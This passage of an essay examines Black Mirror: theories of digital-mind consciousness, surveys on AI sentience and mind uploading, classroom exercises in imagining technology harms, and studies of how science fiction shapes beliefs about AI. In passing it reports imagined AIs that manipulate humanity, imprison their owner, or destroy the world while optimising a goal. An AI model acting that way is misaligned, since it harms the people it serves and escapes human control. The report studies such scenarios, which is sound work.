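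The episodes assume something close to what philosophers call functionalism, which defines pain by its causes and effects. Damage causes pain, and pain causes distress, avoidance and memories of having been hurt. On this view, a program that reproduces all those causes and effects has the pain, whatever hardware it runs on. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) notes that people who hold this view would accept that a computer can simulate a conscious mind, while others argue that consciousness is rooted in biology and can't exist in silicon.

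The philosopher John Searle illustrated the objection by pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. A simulated brain might likewise produce every word and scream without feeling anything. Functionalists reply that simulating some things reproduces them, since a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness can be reproduced this way, and nobody knows how to test that, because a perfect copy would give the same answers whether or not it was conscious.

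One scientific theory supports Matt's view. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a conventional digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) tests this theory with a thought experiment much like a scene from "White Christmas".

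It imagines a twin of Tononi whose brain can switch between living neurons and digital ones. Experimenters torture him while he is running on the digital neurons. They then adjust the living neurons to match what the digital ones went through and switch him back, so he remembers all of it. They tell him not to be upset, because his brain was only a simulation at the time, so nobody felt anything, and it was all a joke. Then they propose to do it again, but promise to wipe his memory before switching him back.

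Most people in his position would refuse. But a defender of the theory can answer that the twin's horror is misplaced, because the adjustment has given him a vivid memory of something that never happened to anyone. That answer is consistent, but the paper goes on to argue that it raises a problem for Tononi himself. The digital twin seems to have the same reasons as Tononi for insisting that he is conscious. If those reasons can mislead the twin, it is hard to see how Tononi knows that they don't mislead him too.

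Specialists mostly lean towards Brooker's assumption. Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Some considered it parochial to suppose that only living tissue could have experiences, and participants cited little evidence of any barrier. The main reasons for doubt were theories that require a biological basis, and the possibility that a theory not yet proposed rules digital minds out. People who study digital minds may be more likely than other scientists to think they are possible, and even if they are possible in principle, they may never be built.

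A cookie is also the most favourable case for suffering in a digital mind, because it copies the whole working structure of a brain that was certainly conscious. A chatbot isn't copied from a brain, and it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who have them. If it says it is suffering, that is much weaker evidence than a cookie saying so. Someone could reasonably think Greta's copy would be conscious and today's chatbots aren't.

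### What the public thinks

Surveys of the public have mostly been about AI systems rather than copied people. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience. They found that 67 per cent gave it at least some possibility, but that includes everyone who chose any rating above the bottom of a 100-point scale.

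*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports that one in five American adults surveyed in 2023 believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. A person can hold both views, because somebody who thinks a machine could suffer has a good reason not to want it built.

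In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 Americans similar questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 25 per cent chance that it never would. More respondents supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. People have used much more capable chatbots since these surveys, so opinions may have changed.

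The best evidence on copied minds is a survey of 1,015 American adults from February 2024, published in the Journal of Science Communication in 2025. Respondents rated their support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system" from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The average was 1.72, slightly on the opposed side. They also rated how likely people were to develop the technology, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.76, slightly on the likely side.

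The main result was that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, although stories like "White Christmas" might be expected to put them off. The survey sorted viewing into four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with about 0.27 more points of support on a five-point scale, after controlling for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion, total viewing and interest in science news. That makes a substantial difference of about 0.8 points between the lowest and highest levels. Following science and technology news predicted support more strongly, at 0.42 points a step.

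The researchers also tested whether narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, explained the link. They asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt when watching science fiction. Immersion did not predict support for uploading, but it did predict a slightly stronger belief that people will develop it (0.09 points for each step up the immersion scale).

The survey can't show that science fiction made anyone like the idea of uploading. Each person answered only once, and people already excited by strange technology probably watch more science fiction. The researchers acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction. The survey also asked about "science fiction movies or television shows" in general, so a *Star Trek* fan who has never seen *Black Mirror* counts the same as someone who has watched every episode. And a person can support uploading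 while caring a great deal about how uploaded people are treated, as many admirers of "San Junipero" may.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch "White Christmas", "San Junipero" or an unrelated drama, then ask them whether people should develop mind uploading and whether a copy would deserve legal protection. "White Christmas" might well lower support for the technology while raising concern for the copies, and researchers who asked only the first question would miss the rise in concern.

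## Does the comparison help people think about technology?

People who call a new product "so Black Mirror" have noticed that it might go wrong, but they haven't worked out how, for whom or how badly. The comparison helps if they go on to ask those questions. Critics think the series discourages people from asking them, because it is gloomy and shallow, leaves out politics and makes disaster look inevitable. Teachers who use the series in class disagree, and an experiment that used stories other than Black Mirror gives their view some support.

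### Is it too gloomy?

People were complaining about gloomy science fiction before Black Mirror became famous in America. In August 2014, more than three months before the series reached American Netflix, The Dish's *A Future Without Fear* quoted at length from Michael Solana's essay for Wired. Solana complained that dystopias had grown from a niche within science fiction into a cliché. He thought AI, biotechnology, nuclear energy and treatments for ageing could produce "a brilliant world", but only if writers told stories in which tools help people build it.

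Louis Anslow made the same complaint about *Black Mirror* in The Guardian in April 2025, the month the seventh series came out. Anslow runs the Pessimists Archive, which documents past alarms about new technology. In *Luddite Populism*, a recorded conversation with Anslow, Tracinski describes the "Black Mirror fallacy" as a piece of "science folklore" and links it to hostility towards technology on both the left and the right. "Folklore" fits some uses of the title, since people who have never seen "Nosedive" can still repeat the claim that China has copied it.

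Doug Hill (2017) had already answered the Wired essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, which an engineers' association publishes. He thinks technology enthusiasts "don't worry nearly enough". His example is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who at first dismissed the suggestion that fake news had influenced the 2016 American election as "a pretty crazy idea" and later backed down. Hill values stories whose writers accept that things can go horribly wrong, though he doesn't want people to hide in fear.

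Hill's reply works well for the public as a whole. Companies spend heavily on advertising the benefits of their products, so a person who watches a gloomy episode has usually heard the other side. The reply works less well for somebody trying to judge one product. "Be Right Back" follows a single mourner, so viewers can't learn from it how many others would find such a service a comfort. Brooker told NPR that he doesn't check his stories with experts, "for fear of them telling me that I've got it all wrong". A dramatist can work that way, but the resulting episode shows only that somebody can imagine a harm, not that the harm is likely. Excessive worry can also hurt people, though dramas are unlikely to show it. If alarm keeps a useful medical implant off the market, the patients it would have helped are worse off.

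Brooker has sometimes tried to be more cheerful. According to Prospect's *The Netflix effect*, he began the third series by asking himself what viewers would expect, and wrote "San Junipero" as "a more hopeful take". But people don't call a pleasant gadget "so Black Mirror", so the happy episodes do little to make the phrase less negative.

### "What if phones, but too much"

The best-known joke about the series is a tweet by the American writer Daniel Mallory Ortberg: "Next on Black Mirror: what if phones but too much". Gorton (2019) repeats a description of it as the "canonical Black Mirror burn" in *Charlie Brooker*, an interview for the magazine Dazed. The joke is that Brooker exaggerates a familiar device and announces that the result is bad. The Hedgehog Review calls the summary fair and adds that the best episodes barely depend on technology. It reads "The Entire History of You" as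 an old story about a jealous husband, in which the recordings mostly show that certainty about the past matters less than people think.

Harris's *In defence of Black Mirror* (2016) replied to critics of the third series that science fiction works by exaggerating one feature of the present. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, for example, took early reproductive technology and class inequality and imagined a society that breeds people into castes. Harris also thinks Brooker is satirising the rush to adopt corporate gadgets without asking who gains power from them, and that the critics are wrong to think he is mocking the stupidity of the people who use them.

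Brooker took the joke well. According to The Escapist, he has acknowledged writing "Playtest" in response to it. He expected to hear it again about "Smithereens" (2019), in which a driver named Chris takes an intern hostage to reach the head of a social media company. Chris had glanced at a notification while driving and crashed, killing his girlfriend. In Den of Geek's *Black Mirror season 5's Charlie Brooker*, Brooker said Chris's big speech was deliberately that of "an unhinged guy waving his fist at the App Store". In Balance's *Charlie Brooker and Annabel Jones on pursuing hope in the technology age*, he mocks the idea that he wants young people to put down their screens and climb a tree.

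Andrew Scott, who plays Chris, told Gorton that after such a mistake you can blame yourself or "the powers that be", but that both exist. Jones added that companies design their apps to be addictive. Unlike "phones are bad", these remarks lead to questions that people could investigate, such as whether an app should send notifications to somebody who is driving.

The satire defence justifies exaggeration in the programme better than it justifies comparing real technology to the programme. Viewers of "Nosedive" know that Brooker has exaggerated. But when a journalist calls a real loyalty scheme "so Black Mirror", readers can't tell which parts of the episode apply. They would have to identify the feature Brooker exaggerated, then check whether the scheme has it and to what degree.

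### Where are the regulators?

*Prosthetic Gods* (2026), a podcast by the bioethicist James Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, devoted an episode to what *Black Mirror* leaves out. According to its programme notes, viewers rarely see a legislature, a regulator or "anyone organizing with anybody else", so "the only available moral is individual failure". The notes also call technology the villain of almost every episode, although people cause the harm in most of them. But the notes are mostly right about institutions. Liam and Ffion never ask whether a husband has any legal right to his wife's memories, and Mike and Amanda don't complain to a medical regulator about Rivermind. Governments do appear, but they pay for robotic bees that spy on people, or ban a way of storing minds without rescuing the woman already stored in a toy monkey.

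In a review for the journal boundary 2 that discusses the first six episodes, Zachary Loeb points out that the characters never ask who made the memory grain, who profits from it, where the recordings go or whether anybody resisted it. Without answers, a viewer can finish "The Entire History of You" having learned only not to behave like Liam. Loeb contrasts the grain with Google Glass, camera spectacles that Google presented as the future and then shelved, partly because the public objected. He also notes that nobody in the series seems to wonder who assembled their devices or where the old ones go.

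The show's choice of characters also limits its picture of who technology harms. In *Black Mirror Writer's Room*, a set of slides for a software engineering class at George Mason University in Virginia, Johnson-Matthews points out that many protagonists are white and fairly well off, whereas technology disproportionately harms people on the margins. Her real-world examples include a passport system that rejected a black man's photograph because of a fault in its facial recognition.

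Loeb concedes that a mock documentary about the grain's manufacturer would have been less disturbing than the story of the marriage. Brooker told NPR that he isn't trying to influence policy. Some episodes he wrote after Loeb's comments, notably "Joan Is Awful" and "Common People", do show the decisions of the company behind the technology.

People who use Black Mirror to discuss technology can supply what its stories lack. "Joan Is Awful" has no union in it, and the two women solve their problem by breaking in and destroying a computer. The actors who cited the episode in 2023 went on strike and won rules about consent. Britain's data protection regulator also uses the series to introduce the misuse of personal data. But the actors' union and the regulator already knew what they wanted, and someone who has only watched the episodes won't learn from them that a union or a regulator might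 help.

### Giving up, or building it anyway

Loeb's most serious charge is that the series teaches "inured acceptance". In "Fifteen Million Merits", Bing lives in a room whose walls show adverts and talent shows. He gets onto the main talent show, where he threatens to kill himself and denounces the whole system. A judge then offers him a regular slot for his rants, and his protest becomes another programme. A viewer could easily conclude that resistance is useless. Loeb suspects that watching such stories works as a penance, and that people feel bad for an hour and then carry on as before.

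This is compatible with the complaint that the series' gloom turns people against new technology, because people can dislike a product, expect no better and buy it anyway. Hill nearly concedes this when he says that dystopias are "too easily dismissed" as entertainment. But Loeb offers no evidence from viewers. Researchers could get some by showing one group "Fifteen Million Merits" and another an unrelated drama, then asking both whether they would sign a petition, support a law or stop using a service. The episode might make people less willing to do these things, as Loeb fears, or more willing.

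Loeb also thinks the series is worth having if people use it to talk about their fears without being called Luddites. Such talk sometimes changes products. Balance's interview gives the example of phones, which companies built to hold people's attention but later gave overuse warnings, partly because they worried about a backlash.

A different fear is that developers treat the stories as a list of ideas. In a 2021 joke, the comedy writer Alex Blechman imagined a company announcing that it had finally built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The fear is more plausible because Brooker tries to invent technology that viewers will want. He told NPR that viewers "probably will" have it "in 10 months' time".

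Eugenia Kuyda's griefbot is the closest example of a developer getting an idea from an episode, but she already ran a chatbot company and might have had the idea without "Be Right Back". Her doubts about the bot echo the episode's ending, which suggests that the episode also gave her a reason for caution. A convincing example would be a developer who got the idea from an episode and had no other likely source for it.

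### Writing an episode in class

Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has students write *Black Mirror* episodes of their own. She described the method in How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*. A group of computer scientists had recently proposed that authors of research papers should discuss how people might misuse their work, and some researchers objected that they couldn't be expected to guess. Fiesler's answer was that speculation is a skill, so students should practise it. Her "Black Mirror Writers Room" goes roughly like this:

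1. The teacher introduces the series by setting episodes beside recent controversies, which helps students who have never seen it.
2. Small groups each take an issue, such as social media privacy, biased algorithms or online harassment.
3. Each group decides where the technology might go next, keeping it only a step beyond what exists.
4. The group works out what harm could follow and which fictional person's story would show it best.
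5. The students write a short description of their episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix listing, and present it to the class.
6. Everyone discusses how to prevent the outcome, including what the engineers could do, and imagines a "Light Mirror" in which the technology makes life better.

In Johnson-Matthews's version, students spend about ten minutes writing down ideas alone, then half an hour each on the group discussion, the story and the pitch. A week later they present the episode again, with real headlines that resemble it and suggestions for preventing what happens in it.

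One of Fiesler's classes imagined software that detects illness from people's posts and sends them medicine, which didn't seem very sinister. Then the class supposed that the software was designed only to make a profit, so it would calculate whether a depressed person was more likely to buy antidepressants or heroin. The technology was the same in both versions, so the class could see that the danger came from the company's incentive.

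Fiesler uses a second exercise, "speculative regulation", to fill in the law and politics that episodes omit. Students watch "Be Right Back" and discuss what laws, contracts and customs would exist in a world with the episode's androids. She then gives them difficult cases, such as a divorced man who wants a robot copy of his dead child when his former wife strongly objects. In others, students decide who is liable for what a robot does, or whether a robot can have custody of a living child. By the end of the first session, her students had drafted fairly complex rules, including clauses the android company would have to put in its terms of service.

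In *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 university instructors to find out how the Writers Room works for other teachers. Ten had used Fiesler's exercise and two had invented something similar. The instructors said students enjoyed the exercise, worked well together and drew on what they had learned earlier in the course. One, who taught machine learning, was reluctant to lecture on ethics and valued the exercise as another way to get students thinking about the subject.

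Some of the students' stories were good. In one, an AI system interviews an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact, and its verdict bars the applicant from every future job. In another, a medical app has replaced human diagnosis and fails to recognise a pandemic.

The most common subjects were COVID-19, work, surveillance and health technology, but a few students imagined machines that get out of control. One group invented a home assistant whose increasingly rigid rules imprison its owner. Fiesler's own students had earlier imagined a "benevolent" AI that manipulates everyone on Earth to keep the peace, until it notices that the planet is overpopulated. Both machines pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, which is the central idea in fears of a misaligned superintelligence. So people asked for a *Black Mirror* plot can still think of that danger, even though teachers mostly suggest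 near-term harms as topics.

The instructors saw problems as well. Students who didn't know the series needed more help. One instructor was uneasy about asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some students might come from countries where the police already had it. Another, Morgan Ames, had seen designers in industry do similar exercises and almost always imagine a middle-class white user. The interviews partly support this, since the instructors recalled many stories about class inequality and several about gender, but none of the examples they gave involved race.

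These interviews are weak evidence that the exercise improves anyone's judgement. Klassen and Fiesler found the instructors mainly through social media and a public list of people who had used the exercise, so teachers who disliked it were probably less likely to take part. Nobody tested the students or compared them with a class that had an ordinary lecture. Klassen and Fiesler also doubt that a single session would change students permanently.

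Other teachers and designers have adapted the idea. Everyday Ethics' *Black Mirror Brainstorming* describes a version for teams of three or four designers in industry, who start from a hypothetical about their own product and list the harm the product could do. In NMD Projects' *Future headlines exercise*, students imagine that their design has become the worldwide standard and write headlines about what went well and what went badly. The class then votes for the most hopeful and the most atrocious plausible futures. The vote is a useful addition because it makes students think about likelihood and benefits as well as harm.

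### An experiment with healthcare stories

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured some of what Klassen and Fiesler's instructors could only describe. The researchers asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to fill in a form about an AI health product's intended use, benefits and possible harms.

One group filled in the form straight away. A second group first read short stories in which such products help or harm somebody. A third group discussed the stories with experts simulated by an AI before filling in the form. AI also wrote the stories, by simulating how people might use each product. In one simulation, software scores a therapy patient's stress from a tense jaw and a flat voice, and suggests that the patient may be hiding emotion in a "Southeast Asian expression style".

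The researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types. In the group without stories, three types accounted for 79.1 per cent of the answers: damage to health or well-being (32.3 per cent), loss of a service or benefit (24.2 per cent) and invasion of privacy (22.6 per cent). The other groups' answers were more varied. Only people who had discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

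Zhao and colleagues summarised this variety with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that fall into each type. *H* is zero if everybody names the same type of harm, and about 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

| Group | Entropy of harms | Equivalent number of types (of 17) | Entropy of benefits | Equivalent number of types (of 18) |
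|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.329 | 5.0 | 2.407 | 5.3 |
| Read stories | 2.927 | 7.6 | 3.242 | 9.5 |
| Discussed stories | 3.701 | 13.0 | 3.868 | 14.6 |

The differences between the groups are large and statistically significant, but participants may have taken some of their answers from the stories. Someone who has just read about a stress monitor that misjudges a patient's culture can easily write down "cultural harm". The third group also had simulated experts to prompt them, and probably spent longer thinking about the product. The two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa score of 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

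A more varied list may not be more accurate either. Someone who names thirteen kinds of harm may have included ten that will never happen. Variety is most useful early in a project, when designers want to overlook as little as possible. To decide what to fix first, they need to know how likely and serious each harm is, which the study didn't test.

The stories in this study also differed from *Black Mirror* by including benefits as well as harms, and people who read them thought of a wider range of both. Someone who says "so Black Mirror" usually has one bad outcome in mind. Fiesler's "Light Mirror" is a sensible correction, although she admits the cheerful plots tend to be less compelling.

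### A device that started showing adverts

Brooker's Amazon device, an intercom and photo frame, began showing adverts he couldn't turn off. He told NPR, "I didn't realize I was buying a billboard for my house." Anyone who has seen "Common People" might call that very Black Mirror, but the comparison leaves several questions unanswered.

| Question | A first answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does it harm? | Everyone in the house, slightly. A disabled person who relies on such a device to call for help could suffer more, because unplugging it would be dangerous. |
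| How likely is the harm? | The adverts are already there. Most owners can still unplug the device, so few of them risk being trapped as Amanda is. |
| Who could prevent it? | Amazon could add an off switch. Lawmakers could require companies to tell buyers in advance that adverts may appear later. |
| What is the benefit? | The intercom and the photo frame are useful. Adverts may also keep the price down, which would matter most to poorer buyers. |

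These answers are rough, and Amazon's sales figures or a survey of owners might change them. But they turn the unease into a specific complaint, that the company changed the device after people had paid for it. A consumer regulator could investigate that complaint, but would have nothing to investigate in a letter calling the device "so Black Mirror."

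## Does watching science fiction change beliefs about AI?

Surveys have found only weak and inconsistent links between watching science fiction and beliefs about AI. Devoted fans are more wary of some technologies than other people are and more enthusiastic about others, but hardly any of the research can show that watching science fiction caused these differences. In one small experiment using clips from the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", students who saw more of the episode felt more sympathy for its digital copy of a person, but had similar opinions about conscious AI in general to students who saw less.

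People often say that fiction has influenced them. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 121 people how much science fiction had shaped their views of AI, and 113 reported at least some influence. But the researchers recruited through online forums about science fiction and AI, and through their contacts, so their sample probably included an unusual number of fans. People are also poor judges of where their opinions come from. Somebody who fears robots may blame *The Terminator* because it is the first robot film that comes to mind.

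### Cultivation and narrative transportation

Researchers have two main theories of how a television drama could change what viewers believe. The American communication scholar George Gerbner developed the older one, cultivation, from the late 1960s. He argued that long exposure to television's recurring stories brings viewers' beliefs about the world closer to what those stories show. Crime is the standard example. Violence is far more common on television than in most people's lives, and heavy viewers tend to overestimate their own chance of encountering it. The theory attributes this effect to repetition, so no single programme has to persuade anyone. The correlations between viewing and belief are usually small, around 0.1, so viewing accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in belief.

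The other theory is narrative transportation, which Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe as an immersion in which all of a person's mental processes concentrate on the events of a story. An absorbed viewer has little attention left for objections, so even a single drama may persuade them of something they would dispute in a lecture.

The two theories predict different things for an anthology like *Black Mirror*, whose stories share a mood but not a plot. Cultivation depends on messages that recur across stories. Most of the stories involve spying, social media or digital copies of people, and a person, company or state nearly always causes the harm. A heavy viewer should therefore come to expect that convenient technology will turn out badly and that somebody will be to blame. The same viewer shouldn't become especially afraid of robot dogs, because they hunt people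 in only one episode. Gerbner had in mind thousands of hours of viewing, whereas the whole series takes about 35 hours to watch, less television than many people watch in a fortnight.

If transportation into a story is what changes beliefs, one absorbing episode could change what a viewer thinks about its subject. "Nosedive" might make people worry about ratings. "White Christmas" might make them dread mind uploading and "San Junipero" might make them want it, so the view of someone who saw both could end up nearly unchanged. Anthology viewers also have only about an hour to grow attached to a character, while viewers of a conventional series have years.

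A survey could help distinguish the theories by asking viewers which episodes they have seen and how absorbed they were. If cultivation theory is right, the number of episodes seen should predict viewers' beliefs, whereas if transportation theory is right, it should matter more which episodes they saw.

Neither theory settles which danger *Black Mirror* would make people fear. Cultivation researchers expect television to have the most influence where viewers have no experience of their own, as with superintelligence. But they also expect a story to have more influence when it matches something in the viewer's life, as stories about adverts and ratings would. The show's near-present setting may also add to its influence. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes earlier research in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world,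 but did so less when the story was fantastical.

Stories persuade people in many experiments. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, analysed 30 systematic reviews and found that stories had an advantage overall, though the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics. Some of those stories were patients' accounts of medical decisions, which are very different from thrillers.

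An experiment with a television thriller had a different result. In part of the research for *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, participants read a recap of an episode of *The X-Files*, a series about government conspiracies and aliens, and watched its last eight minutes. One group answered questions about the conspiracy before watching and another answered them afterwards. The researchers concluded that such fiction did not persuade people. Eight minutes may be too short for anyone to become absorbed, but the result is a reason not to assume that viewers believe the fiction they enjoy.

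### Killer robots and science fiction fans

Three American studies from 2018–2022 have shaped most of the discussion about AI. Their data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Few people had talked with a capable AI before then, so the studies are better evidence about that period than about today.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films about killer robots turn people against autonomous weapons. They published the research in 2018 and describe it in an article for Good Authority, where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether using the term "killer robots" in the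 question made people more hostile to the weapons.

The label made no significant difference, and across the whole sample, neither did a reminder of the films. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted fans only. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained in their own words why they feared letting machines decide whom to kill.

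The link between seeing many films and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, since people were not randomly assigned to watch the films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the order of the questions did not depend on who was answering. It suggests that fans draw on the films when they judge the weapons, at least when they have just been reminded of the films. But the effect appeared in one small group and not in the sample as a whole, so it may be due to chance.

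### Do people who find screen AI realistic fear a takeover?

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 American adults from spring 2020. Respondents could tick as many answers as they liked to a question about what AI can do. About half (624 people) ticked "replace human jobs", 532 ticked "run surveillance on people" and 228 ticked "take over the world".

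The study is best known for comparing people who think entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who don't. In the published counts, more of the first group expected surveillance than expected a takeover. The abstract could easily give the opposite impression, because it says this group was readier to picture real AI as an emotional companion or a destroyer of the world than as a spy or a rival for jobs.

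| Belief about real AI | Think screen AI is realistic | Think it is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) |
| I could have an emotional relationship with one | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) |

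Among people who found screen AI realistic, nearly twice as many ticked surveillance as ticked a takeover. They were much more open than the sceptics to a relationship with an AI, more optimistic, and less likely to tick jobs or surveillance. On the takeover question, the two groups were only five percentage points apart. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of .005 for that gap, but a standard chi-square test on their own counts gives about .19. If the groups didn't differ, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in five.

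If anything, this pattern counts against the claim about *Black Mirror*, since the people who found AI on screen most realistic were less likely to think of surveillance. But finding fiction realistic isn't the same as watching a lot of it. People's beliefs about AI could also affect how realistic they find fiction, because somebody who already thinks a machine could love them will naturally find *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, more realistic.

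The survey's question about where people get their information suits the claim better. Those who named entertainment as a source had 1.39 times the odds of ticking jobs, and the same was true for surveillance, but they were no more likely than others to tick a takeover. People who named the news showed a similar pattern, with odds ratios of 1.45 and 1.57. Part of this may come from the survey's design. People could tick several sources and several abilities, and someone who ticks many boxes on one question will probably do so on the next.

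Nader and colleagues also asked about 15 named films, series and games, and respondents found *Black Mirror* the most realistic. Its portrayal of AI seemed realistic to 56.9 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for the *Terminator* films. If viewers learn more from stories they find believable, the series was better placed than the other titles to influence their beliefs about AI.

People disagreed, however, about whether *Black Mirror* portrays AI negatively, with 26.0 per cent calling its portrayal negative, 26.4 per cent positive and 40.2 per cent a mixture. For *Terminator*, 34.7 per cent said negative and 16.1 per cent positive. The split over *Black Mirror* is surprising because people use the series' title to complain about technology. One explanation is that the question was about AI, and the AI in the series seldom does anything wicked by itself. A viewer could blame the officer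 in "White Christmas" and feel only pity for the cookie. The published results don't compare the beliefs of people who had seen the series with those of people who hadn't, so they don't show whether watching it changed beliefs about AI.

Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them film clips, including some from *Terminator 2*. Participants raised worries about bias, privacy and surveillance more often than about doomsday. Only one thought a doomsday scenario was realistic. That person rejected the film's version and instead described an AI, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that destroys the world by accident while "trying to optimize some product". This is close to what people mean by a misaligned superintelligence.

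### A survey that asked the same people twice

To see whether the viewing or the opinion came first, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Then they tested whether people's viewing in March predicted how their support changed.

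Brewer and colleagues found no clear link between watching science fiction and beliefs about AI. They measured viewing on a four-level scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and each step up predicted views of AI that were 0.02 points more favorable, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Each step up in following technology news predicted views that were 0.10 points more favorable, or about 0.3 points between the lowest and highest levels. They had expected the news result because coverage during the months studied presented AI as progress more often than as a danger.

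Six months is a short time to look for cultivation, though. Someone who had watched science fiction for twenty years would presumably have absorbed its lessons long before March 2020, so their effect would appear in the survey as an existing opinion rather than a change. But science fiction viewing didn't predict support in the March answers either, once the researchers controlled for factors such as education, income and reliance on technology.

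An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. When Brewer and colleagues looked at combinations of habits, they found that science fiction went with growing support among people who also followed technology news, and with shrinking support among people who often talked about technology with family, friends or co-workers. Their coefficients give the change in support for each step of science fiction viewing as

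0.02 + 0.06 × *news* − 0.09 × *talk*,

where *news* and *talk* each run from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). For somebody who follows the news daily and rarely discusses technology, that is a rise of 0.20 points a step. For somebody who discusses it daily and ignores the news, it is a fall of 0.25. Probably very few people fit either description, and the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

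The result for conversation is still interesting, because remarks like "this is so Black Mirror" bring science fiction into chats about new gadgets. If frightening examples come up more easily than cheerful ones, people who both watch science fiction and talk about technology might sour on a technology together. This is only a possible explanation, because the survey didn't record what people said.

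The survey also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Thirteen per cent described a danger, 9 per cent described progress and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Frequent science fiction viewers were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely than others to describe a danger. Watching science fiction seems to have given them examples of AI without making them more afraid of it.

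*Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times. *Star Trek*, in fifth place, came up five times, and *Black Mirror* wasn't in the top five. So hardly any of the nearly 2,000 Americans thought first of *Black Mirror* when they heard the words "artificial intelligence", more than three years after Netflix had released the third series worldwide. A question about "new technology" or "your phone" might have produced more mentions. The show may also have changed how people thought about AI without being the first example that came to mind.

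### Why the results disagree

Science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons in 2018, neither more nor less supportive of AI in 2020, and more supportive of mind uploading in the 2024 survey. One likely reason is that people choose what they watch. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half love gadgets. Among the gadget lovers, 60 per cent watch science fiction and 80 per cent support AI. Among the others, 20 per cent watch it and 40 per cent support AI. Even if watching had no effect on anyone, a survey would find that 56 of the 80 viewers (70 per cent) support AI, compared with 64 of the 120 non-viewers (53 per cent), a gap of 17 percentage points.

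Researchers can remove such a gap by comparing gadget lovers only with other gadget lovers, provided they measured who loves gadgets. Brewer and colleagues measured several related traits. Distrust of armies or governments could similarly explain why fans dislike autonomous weapons, since it may also draw people to films about machines that go out of control.

Science fiction also includes very different portrayals of AI. Nader and colleagues found that 45.7 per cent of people thought *Wall-E*, a cartoon about a lonely cleaning robot, showed AI positively, and only 9.0 per cent thought it showed AI negatively. If *Wall-E* made its viewers more positive about AI and *The Terminator* made its viewers more negative, the two effects could cancel out and the average would show no change.

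Finally, the studies measure different things. Respondents who tick "take over the world" are saying what they think AI can do, not that they fear a takeover or expect one. Opposition to autonomous weapons is a view on policy. In Nader and colleagues' results, people who found AI on screen realistic ticked "take over the world" at least as often as the sceptics did, yet they were far more optimistic.

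The newest survey of media and AI, *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), applies cultivation theory to AI that could match people at most mental work. It separates news from entertainment, and what people think from what they feel. Cultivation researchers have long made a similar distinction between "first-order" effects, on estimates of how common or likely something is, and "second-order" effects, on attitudes towards it. A film could convince somebody that human-level AI is coming soon without making them dread it, or frighten somebody who still thinks it is centuries away.

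### Experiments with *Black Mirror* and a robot film

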